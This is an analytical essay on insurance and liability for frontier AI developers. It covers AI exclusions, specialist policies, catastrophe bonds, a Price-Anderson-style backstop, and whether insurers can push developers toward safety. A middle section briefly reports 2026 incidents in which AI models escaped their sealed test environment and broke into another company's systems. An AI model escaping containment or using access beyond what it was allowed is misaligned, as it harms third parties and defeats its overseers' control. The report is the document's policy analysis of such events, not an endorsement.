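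Some frontier developers are much richer than Marlow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. A company with that much money would have to pay a $100 billion judgment in full, so it would have good reason to insure. It would still be judgment-proof against the $400 billion disaster that Brindle's model might cause. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers might compete with the victims for the remaining assets.

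### Exclusions and specialist policies

Most businesses that use AI have never bought insurance for it. They rely on general policies that do not mention AI, an arrangement insurers call silent cover. According to the broker Aon, more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is covered this way.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to companies' general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, a private company that drafts forms for much of the industry, wrote three of them. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, if they arose from generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products and finished work (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing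 as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

The news site The Information reported in April that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. By midyear, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

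These numbers measure permission to exclude AI from coverage, and an insurer may never use that permission. Bloomberg Law describes the actual rollout of the exclusions as limited. The insurer AIG said it adopts the standard forms automatically, and the Insurance Services Office did not know in July how many insurers were applying the exclusions to customers.

CSIS also reproduces a table that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A risk excluded from seven types of policy can still be insured under the eighth, and no business expects its employment policy to pay for a data breach, so the total makes coverage look worse than it is.

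Insurance professionals disagree about how much AI cover insurers have withdrawn. A broker writing in Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026) was too optimistic in saying that most AI losses were already covered and that professional, cyber and directors' policies had no AI exclusions. The insurer W.R. Berkley had introduced an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' policies in 2025. It applies to any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of a false accusation. No leading court case has yet settled how broadly such wording applies.

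CSIS wants the state commissioners to agree on how broad an exclusion may be. That could prevent the broadest wording, but a commissioner who rejects an exclusion cannot easily make an insurer sell the policy without it. Customers also have some power. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if they imposed AI exclusions.

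A few specialist insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly:

| Seller | What it covers | Highest limit reported |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than agreed | $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents certified against AIUC's own standard | $50 million |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | $25 million |
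| Testudo | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | Not reported |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | Agents that exceed their authority or give unsafe output, at small and medium-sized businesses | Not reported |

These policies mostly suit companies that use AI. A policy with a $50 million limit could pay a large share of the hospital patients' claims, but it would cover only 0.05% of the losses from Marlow's possible disaster.

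### The cover that developers hold

The leading developers have the usual corporate insurance policies, but few details are public. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that people familiar with the policy disagreed about the amount, so $300 million is best read as an upper estimate.

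The clearest example of a large claim is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors who said it had used their books illegally to train its models. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not cover the whole sum. Anthropic had paid $300 million by the end of 2025 and still listed $1.2 billion as a liability in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*.

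In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies must publish before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said that it might be unable to insure some AI risks on reasonable terms or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in such a filing, but insurers also report a lack of cover. The head of Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy, and could afford, billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

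Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. If Marlow put $1 billion into a captive, that money would be set aside for claims, but it would be Marlow's own money, so the victims of a $100 billion disaster could still collect only $10 billion in total.

### What followed the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their sealed environment during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August.

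Hugging Face would have had difficulty claiming damages from OpenAI. The two companies had no contract at the time, and CSIS says that none of the summer's break-ins caused substantial real-world harm, which would limit any damages. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of compute to strengthen other organisations' defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its study in September. CSIS describes no lawsuit or insurance payment arising from the break-ins.

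If a victim did sue, a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor might not cover damage by the company's own runaway agent. Security chiefs who reviewed the incident advised companies to check how their insurance defines the term.

The Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting new exclusions for AI agents, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Insurers were evidently already worried about agents, though CSIS also presents the exclusions as part of the market's reaction to the break-in. Cowbell's new policy, described in National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, suggests that some insurers also see a business opportunity in covering the risks from agents.

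### Why insurers avoid losses that come together

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million, so it can operate with modest reserves.

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and that any serious defect would affect them all. The insurer's average annual loss is still $10 million, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. To be sure of paying, it needs about $1 billion in reserve. If investors want an extra 8 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs $80 million a year, eight times the average loss. The price of each policy rises from about $12,000 to $90,000, although each customer's own risk is unchanged.

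Insurers normally share large risks with reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. This works less well when the same few models are used everywhere, because a reinsurer's clients would all make claims at once if one failed. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as one did for cyberattacks. They are probably right about ordinary losses such as the hospital's, but experience with thousands of small claims would not make it cheaper to hold a $1 billion reserve.

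### Compulsory cover and catastrophe bonds

A government could make developers buy insurance. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory cover modelled on that for nuclear power. This would override Marlow's reluctance to pay $100 million a year, but it would not create an insurer able to pay $100 billion. Requiring that much cover would therefore amount to a ban on Marlow's model, while requiring only $50 million would add a negligible cost for Marlow.

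*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends requiring only a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks. Trout would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would not let them meet the requirement with captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. If five developers each put $1 billion into a mutual, the victims of any one of them could draw on $5 billion. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but AIUC did not fund the article.

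AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which would raise money from investors to cover AI disasters. The investors pay into a separate company, which keeps their money in safe assets, and the developer pays them an annual fee. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes towards the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. Because the full sum is set aside at the start, payment to victims does not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

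The proposal sets the fee at the expected annual loss plus four to six times that loss, to compensate investors for how little anyone knows about the risk. With an expected loss of 2 percent, the fee is

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the money invested. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. That is a useful addition to today's policies, but it is at most half a percent of $100 billion. On the same formula, bonds covering Marlow's whole risk would cost it $500 million to $700 million a year, even if investors accepted that the chance of disaster was only 0.1 percent. They would also have to put up more money than there was in all the world's catastrophe bonds at the end of 2025.

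Hurricane bonds attract investors partly because a hurricane rarely affects the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so investors would lose money on the bonds just as their technology shares fell. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could bet against technology shares at the same time.

Somebody must also decide what triggers a payout from the bonds. A court judgment is an accurate but slow trigger. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission, is quicker, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when such an event occurs and releasing it once a court has confirmed that the developer is liable. This market-based remedy would still need a court, and AI Frontiers says that regulators could make the bonds compulsory.

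### A public backstop

The US government already shares the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers under a law passed after September 11, 2001. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI but introduce it in stages, once there are better data on losses. It prefers that developers and their insurers pay first, then the industry, and only then the government. A July 2026 report by 37 co-authors, from AIUC, Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, suggested a first layer of about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

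The law would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance and name an official to certify it. CSIS cites Merck's dispute with its insurers as a warning of what happens when it is unclear whether an event fits a policy's wording. An AI catastrophe would be harder to certify than a terrorist attack, because the official might have to trace thousands of scattered business losses to a fault in one model.

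A government guarantee has a cost even if it is never used, although CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right about insurability, because it would never be triggered. If the first two layers held $20.5 billion, the government would owe $79.5 billion after Marlow's disaster, and a 0.1 percent annual chance of that has an expected cost of about $80 million a year. Unless developers paid that much for the guarantee, taxpayers would be subsidizing them. CSIS's study received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit whose framework for licensing private verifiers Connecticut followed in a June 2026 law. CSIS also recommends such licensing, but separately from the backstop.

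### The market that Price-Anderson built

The preferred model for these layers is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. At the time, private insurers could offer about $60 million of cover for a nuclear plant, while a government study published that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Electricity companies did not want to build reactors with so much of the risk uninsured.

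The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large nuclear reactors to buy all the private insurance available. The government promised another $500 million and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with money from the industry, and the Act now runs until 2065.

The first layer today is private insurance of $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must then contribute up to about $158 million for each large reactor it owns. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. Operators pay no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

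After a $20 billion accident, private insurers would pay $500 million and the other reactors' owners would help to pay $15 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion would be above the limit on liability, so victims could not sue anyone for it. Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate victims, but it has not promised a sum. That is a weaker commitment than CSIS describes when it says the government stands behind both layers.

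No operator could have built this system by contract, because the operator of a plant in Georgia has no commercial reason to insure a competitor's accident in Illinois. Under the Act, it cannot get a licence unless it joins. The Act also makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. After a serious enough accident, operators cannot defend themselves by arguing that they were not at fault, and a single federal court can hear all the cases. Insurers have paid about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no accident has drawn on the second layer.

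Copying the second layer would be harder in AI. Raising $15 billion from five frontier developers would require $3 billion from each, which is 30 percent of Brindle's assets. An AI disaster might also reduce the value of all five companies just when they had to pay. The nuclear regulator knows where every reactor is, but a faulty AI model may be in use at thousands of businesses that share no regulator.

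### Does the cap subsidize risk?

Critics of Price-Anderson say that the liability limit is a hidden subsidy, because operators do not pay for the worst harm they might cause. This also gives operators less reason to reduce the risk. Economists have struggled to measure the subsidy. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor, and a later correction by Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reduced this to about $2.3 million.

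The usual reply is that operators could not have paid the full damages anyway. If a company with $10 billion causes $100 billion of harm, its victims get at most $10 billion without the Act and about $15.5 billion with it. Once the company is bankrupt, unlimited liability takes nothing more from it, so the cap removes little deterrence.

This reply works for Brindle and Marlow but not for a developer with $131 billion. Such a company could pay every victim in full for $100 billion of harm, but a $15.5 billion cap would let it keep most of its money. A nuclear-style cap would be worth more to AI developers as they grow richer.

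The shared layers of cover can exist without a cap on liability. Japan has never limited its nuclear operators' liability, although it required them to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover for a large plant. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, claims against Tokyo Electric Power were many times that amount, and the government had to fund the company to keep it in business. An American AI law could similarly make the developer pay whatever the shared fund did not cover, up to everything it owned.

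Developers would prefer a cap on their liability. Congress offered electricity companies one in 1957 because they would not build reactors without it. Frontier AI developers have been building larger models every year without one, so Congress has much less reason to offer them a cap.

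## Whether insurers can make AI developers more careful

An insurer that covers Brindle's accidents earns more if Brindle has fewer of them. Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) is the best-known argument that this incentive makes insurers useful regulators of safety, sometimes better ones than governments. Insurers see claims from thousands of customers, so they can learn which precautions work, and competition rewards them for finding cheap ones. If a $1 million precaution prevents $3 million of losses, an insurer can require it, cut the premium by $2 million and win customers from its rivals.

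Insurers can also encourage precautions that help other people. According to the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of the 2012 article, car owners buy too few hidden tracking devices because much of the benefit goes to their neighbours, whose cars the devices also protect by deterring thieves. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood also benefits, and insurers often offer a 20 percent discount to owners who install a device.

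The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of this only restores incentives that insurance itself weakens. Suppose Brindle has a 2 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion, and $5 million of testing would halve that chance. Uninsured, Brindle does the testing, because it reduces expected liability by $10 million a year. With full cover at a fixed premium, Brindle has no reason to test. If the insurer offers a $10 million discount for testing, Brindle tests again, but its risk is then 1 percent, the same as if it had never bought insurance.

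### What an insurer has to observe

Insurers have several ways to influence their customers, and each depends on different information.

| Tool | What the insurer must observe |
|---|---|
| Premiums based on risk | How careful this developer is, and how much its care reduces losses |
| Deductibles, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays | The size of the loss |
| Inspections | The developer's systems and records, with staff who understand them |
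| Conditions of cover | Which precautions work, and whether the developer keeps to them |
| Refusal to pay | What the developer did before the accident, and what it said when it applied |
| Safety research | What causes accidents across many customers |

Insurers need the least information to use deductibles, but deductibles work only on customers who will still be able to pay after an accident. If Brindle must pay the first $5 million of each claim, it has a reason to avoid accidents like the hospital's, but the deductible gives it no extra reason to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt it.

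Checking every application is expensive, so insurers often accept the answers and investigate only the customers who later make a claim. If a customer lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay, which can be a cheap way to keep customers honest. But when a liability insurer refuses to pay and the developer has no money, the people who were injured bear the loss, even though they had no part in the lie.

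The other tools require much more knowledge of the customer's business. There is some evidence that monitoring customers can change their behaviour. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and the volunteers became 30 percent safer still once they were monitored. A car's sensors can record speed and braking, but nobody has an equally simple measure of whether an AI developer is being careful.

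### When insurance could reduce harm

Trout accepts much of what Abraham and Schwarcz say. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts prevent more losses than the policy causes through moral hazard. That is possible only if the customer was too careless before it bought insurance. The worse its incentives were, the more an insurer could improve them.

Marlow, for example, can lose only its $10 billion in assets. Suppose that spending $30 million a year on safety work would halve its 0.1 percent annual chance of doing $100 billion of harm. Without insurance, the work would cut Marlow's own expected loss from $10 million to $5 million, which is less than the work would cost. If the law required full cover, the work would cut a fair premium from $100 million to $50 million, so Marlow would gain by doing it. But this assumes that the insurer can see the work and knows what it achieves.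 If the premium stayed at $100 million whether or not Marlow took precautions, Marlow would not take even a $1 million precaution with the same effect, although it would have done so without insurance.

Trout finds several distortions among frontier developers besides their being judgment-proof. They are racing for a market in which the leader may take most of the profit. Each bears the full cost of its safety research while competitors share the benefit, and each would suffer if another company's accident turned the public against AI. They may also be overconfident. If five developers' estimates of the chance of a disaster range from 0.2 to 3 percent, the one with the lowest estimate will probably release its model first.

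Trout expects insurers to make the most difference to catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers, because customers already punish developers whose products hurt them. For example, a hospital can switch to another model if the one it uses loses its records. Trout offers a framework for identifying where insurance might help but does not estimate the size of any of these effects.

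Trout says he completed this research before joining his employer, AIUC, and without its funding. He wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with two of AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist. Its author note lists him as a consultant to the company, so he may have been connected with AIUC before it employed him.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is Trout's strongest example. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the private layer of cover under the Price-Anderson Act, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the plants it insures. The inspectors give each site an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to its premium. These ratings agree fairly well with the public regulator's reports and with a safety index that the operators' institute usually keeps private.

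The insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once per 400 years of operation. The latest government report at the time estimated once per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate was closer.

Insurers charge extra when they are unsure, so a high premium can reflect caution as well as foresight. If each reactor had one accident in 400 years, the 95 or so American reactors would together have one about every four years, but none has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. The insurers' estimate of the accident rate may have been about right for the reactors of the 1970s but much too high for later ones.

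*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than an order of magnitude, "in no small part thanks to insurers". It is hard to know how much of the decline insurers caused, because government inspectors were visiting the same plants, and the operators set up their institute after Three Mile Island to inspect one another. The agreement between the ratings shows that the insurers can recognize a well-run plant. They need that ability to improve plants, but having it does not prove that they improved any.

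More direct evidence comes from underground fuel tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White reported in 2011 that costly leaks fell by more than 20 percent when an American state ended its public clean-up fund and owners had to turn to private insurers. They compared private insurance with a public fund that did not charge according to risk, so the result does not show that insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been. In Trout's wider review of pollution insurance, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made that pollution worse, while cover for large accidents such as oil spills appeared to reduce them.

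### Questionnaires for cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. It hoped that insurers would discover which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. The US market has since grown to $16.5 billion a year, according to *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey and Abraham). But *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this insurance did little to improve security.

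Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires to assess a company's security. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. If a company spent $2 million on better security and halved its expected losses, its premium stayed about the same and its insurer got most of the benefit.

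*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that competition kept insurers' checks superficial, because customers could go to an insurer that asked fewer questions. The lawyers that insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims used the record in court. This reduced the customer's liability but kept insurers from learning what had gone wrong.

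Trout agrees about the lawyers but has a better opinion of the pricing. He uses the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums), which insurers usually want to be between 40 and 60 percent. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers $3 billion and the WannaCry attack cost them $60 million, yet the ratio for the year was only 32.4 percent. By Trout's own standard, a ratio below 40 percent suggests that the insurers were charging too much. The low ratio shows that they could survive a bad year but, as Trout acknowledges, it doesn't show that they could tell a secure company from an insecure one.

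He attributes the much higher losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when people working from home were easier to attack. That is probably part of the explanation, but Schwarcz and Wolff say an unexpected surge in ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, was already under way in 2019. Some insurers then doubled or tripled their premiums.

More recently, according to Trout, cyber insurers have begun scanning their customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some security measures that every customer must adopt. These changes address the main weakness of the questionnaires, but insurers took many years to make them. CSIS praises cyber insurers as the only regulator that kept up with the technology, but also says the market matured without a way to verify customers' security. Both can be true if insurers spread a few basic precautions and could not check much beyond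 them.

### Risks that insurers did not consider

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging for it, even though earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply, and the premium that Chicago's O'Hare airport paid for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The government had to intervene to restore the supply of cover.

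Life insurers had models of epidemics and held capital against them, and they coped fairly well with the COVID-19 pandemic. But insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, and some lost that argument in court.

Trout concludes that insurers can price "known unknowns", risks they recognize but cannot measure well, but fail with "unknown unknowns", risks they have never considered. The distinction is useful, but it makes the insurers' failure look more excusable than it was. Pandemics were hardly unknown in 2019 if life insurers were modelling them, and the business insurers could have examined how a pandemic would affect their own policies.

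He therefore wants insurers to hold regular exercises in which they imagine possible disasters. But when insurers notice a dangerous risk, they may simply stop covering it. In the 1990s they excluded losses from the "millennium bug", though they also pressed customers to fix their computers. In 2026 many have sought permission to exclude AI. Insurers can also price a risk accurately without reducing it. Life insurers set aside enough money for a pandemic, but that did not make one less likely.

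Nuclear insurers had advantages that most cyber insurers lacked. They had a few large customers and employed engineers who could visit them. They also belonged to a single pool, so a plant could not avoid a strict inspector by switching insurers. Cover was compulsory. Operators could not dispute fault after a serious accident, so they had less to gain from hiding evidence.

### Few customers and fast-changing models

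Insurers would have few potential customers in frontier AI, as they do in nuclear power. An insurer could afford to send engineers to five developers, especially if each had a large policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

The technology is much less favourable. A reactor changes little in the year after an inspection, but Brindle may release several new models during a one-year policy. Insurers have little record of past losses, and most of the people who understand the newest models work for the developers. Trout points out that insurers can at least attack an AI model to look for weaknesses, which is far cheaper and safer than testing a reactor to destruction. This should help with faults that show up in a test, but it would help less with a model that behaves well until thousands of businesses are using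 it.

Competition between insurers could also discourage them from improving safety. Suppose the five developers' expected claims total $100 million a year, and one insurer spends $20 million a year on research that reduces them to $60 million. It must charge at least $80 million to cover the claims and the research. A rival that copied the results could charge $65 million and take all its customers. A single insurer would have no rival to copy its research, which is why Trout prefers one.

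### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

Trout compares two laws that would require AI companies to buy insurance.

| | The law he rejects | The law he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small ones | Specified catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
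| May insurers exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| May developers insure themselves through captives? | Yes | No |
| Financial strength of the insurer | No special requirement | A high rating, such as an A from the agency AM Best |

He expects the first law to produce plenty of insurance but little extra safety. Insurers would compete for thousands of customers, offer small policies and wait to see what claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes wherever they could, and the richest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own and which are therefore not independent of them.

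The second law would force an insurer to take catastrophic risks seriously before a catastrophe happened. But Trout thinks ordinary insurers would charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and would probably refuse to offer much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year, if any insurer would sell it.

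His solution is a mutual insurer owned by the developers. It would return any surplus to them, so each would gain from preventing the others' accidents. Developers could also lend it engineers, as nuclear operators do for some of their joint safety work. If they failed to cooperate, the government could make existing insurers create a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

Based on expected losses alone, even $2 billion of cover would not give Marlow enough reason to do the safety work. If the work halved the chance of a $100 billion disaster, the insurer's expected payout would fall from $2 million to $1 million a year. Marlow's expected loss of its own assets would fall by another $5 million. The combined saving of $6 million is still far below the $30 million cost.

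The premium could have a larger effect if it mainly reflected the insurer's uncertainty. If the safety work persuaded the insurer to charge 6 percent instead of 10, Marlow would save $80 million and do the work. However, that depends on whether an inspector could tell useful safety work from work that only looked reassuring. The mutual's premiums would also be lower, so it could not discount them as much.

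A mutual might also be harder to run in AI than in nuclear power. Most electricity companies served different areas, so they lost little by sharing what they knew about safety. But Brindle would be letting its direct competitors' engineers examine its models. If the mutual had only a few members, the developers that most wanted to move fast could form a majority and vote for easy inspections. Trout replies that no single company would control the board, and that members would watch each other closely because they would share the losses. Barring captives and requiring a high rating would also make it harder for the members to set premiums dangerously low.

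### How much the state would have to do

Trout's private regulator would depend on public law at almost every stage. A legislature would have to decide which developers must carry insurance, which risks it must cover and the minimum amount. It would also have to bar insurers from excluding those risks and bar developers from insuring themselves through captives. Insurers are already exempt from much of US competition law, but Trout still wants the government to signal its approval of the mutual.

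In his 2026 article, he puts more hope in a mutual insurer that developers would join voluntarily, and treats compulsory insurance as a fallback. Setting up a mutual would be quicker than waiting for Congress, but the developers that most underestimated the danger would have the least reason to join. He makes the same point about overconfident companies and insurance in general in his earlier article.

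Liability insurance also depends on liability law. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, made this point to California's advisers. Trout would go further and hold developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were careless. When liability depends on carelessness, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry. A single insurer could then limit its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low, and might not want to fund research that would raise them.

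Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could price AI safety even with all this help. They expect insurers to base premiums on revenue and industry, as they did for cyberattack insurance, so developers would see no reward for safety work. Trout answers that crude premiums would still discourage excessive use of AI. If the premium rises in proportion to use, a developer that doubles the use of its model pays twice as much and may expand more slowly. This is a reasonable defence of insurance as a tax on risky activity, though a government could impose such a tax without an insurer. It leaves much of the original claim, that insurers would teach developers to be careful, undefended.

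Insurers might also protect their profits by lobbying for limits on developers' liability, which would reduce claims without preventing harm. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) suggests that insurers have a collective interest in keeping risks high, because people buy less insurance when the world is safer. But insurers have sometimes lobbied for safety measures, as American car insurers did for compulsory airbags. Trout adds that lawyers for injured people lobby against limits on liability, and cites a study that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence on the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. A monopoly insurer owned by the leading AI developers might lobby more effectively, since its owners would be lobbying too.

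The objection with the clearest precedent is that private regulation could delay public regulation. Trout accepts the danger but argues that the two can support each other, as they do in nuclear power. In cybersecurity, however, Schwarcz and Wolff blame misplaced faith in insurers for the government's failure to collect its own data on attacks. Congress did not pass a general reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require tests, audits and incident reports for AI now, although they admit that officials will have many of the same difficulties as insurers.

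Supporters and critics of regulation by insurance agree that more reporting is needed. Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff all welcomed California's 2025 law requiring large developers to disclose their safeguards. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) says disclosure rules could let insurers price a wider range of AI risks. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report safety problems. It considers this the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on.

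## Enforcement without the state

Private rules can start sooner than public ones. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the first were there by mid-October. Illinois made audits compulsory in July 2026, but they do not begin until January 2028. Developers also understand their own models better than officials do. A contract can bind companies in two countries when neither country's law covers both.

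Self-regulation is also easier in frontier AI because the handful of companies involved watch each other closely and expect to keep competing. Each therefore has something to lose if the others stop cooperating. Game theory gives a condition for when that loss is large enough to deter a company from cheating.

### When a promise enforces itself

Suppose two developers, Brindle and Marlow, agree to limit their training runs. In each period, a developer earns *c* if both keep the agreement and *d* if it cheats while the other complies. Once the other discovers the cheating, the agreement collapses and each earns *n* per period from then on. Cheating pays best in the short run and a collapsed agreement pays worst, so *d* > *c* > *n*.

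A developer treats a dollar in the next period as worth δ dollars today, where δ is between 0 and 1. An impatient developer has a low δ, and so does one that doubts the rivalry will last. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ)

Cheating earns *d* once and *n* in every later period, which is worth

d + δn / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δn, or

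δ ≥ (d − c) / (d − n)

If the payoffs are 5 for cheating, 3 for cooperating and 1 after a collapse, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5.

Secrecy makes cooperation much harder. If cheating stays hidden for four periods, the cheat earns 5 in each of them before its payoff drops to 1. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.84. If each period is three months and both developers see a 20 percent chance each quarter that their rivalry will end, δ is at most 0.8. The agreement can then survive if cheating is discovered within a quarter, but not if discovery takes a year. A private agreement therefore needs good auditors as much as a public scheme does.

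The calculation also assumes that the cheat will still care what its rivals do. Suppose one secret training run has an 11 percent chance of giving Brindle a permanent lead worth 20 a period, and otherwise the agreement collapses as before. After cheating, Brindle can expect 0.11 × 20 + 0.89 × 1 = 3.09 a period. That is more than the 3 it gets from cooperating, so Brindle will cheat however patient it is. Developers who expect a decisive winner have a reason to break any agreement backed only by the threat of ending cooperation.

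The punishment also increases the risk to the public, because when Brindle cheats, Marlow responds by returning to unrestricted training, and both companies are then a danger to others.

### Traders, ranchers and villagers

Historians, lawyers and economists have described many groups that kept order with little help from a state. The best-known example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could easily steal from them. Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the merchants shared news of dishonest agents by letter and that no member of the group would hire an agent who had cheated another member, so a single theft could end an agent's career.

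Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in 2012. They read the surviving letters as evidence that the merchants often used courts and also did business with outsiders, and they found little sign of collective boycotts. Greif rejected their reading in a reply the same year. Both sides accept that reputation was important to these merchants. They disagree mainly about whether reputation worked through a closed group and how much the courts contributed.

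Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed in 1990 how a private judge could enforce honesty among merchants who rarely met twice. In their model of the medieval law merchant, a trader pays the judge a small fee to find out whether a new partner has any unpaid judgments. Only traders who have paid the fee can later bring a complaint. The judge can't seize property, but he records any cheat who refuses to pay damages. Nobody who checks the record will trade with that cheat, so a cheat who wants to keep trading pays. The model shows that such a system can work if the judge is honest. Their main historical example, the Champagne fairs, is weaker because the counts of Champagne provided courts and officials.

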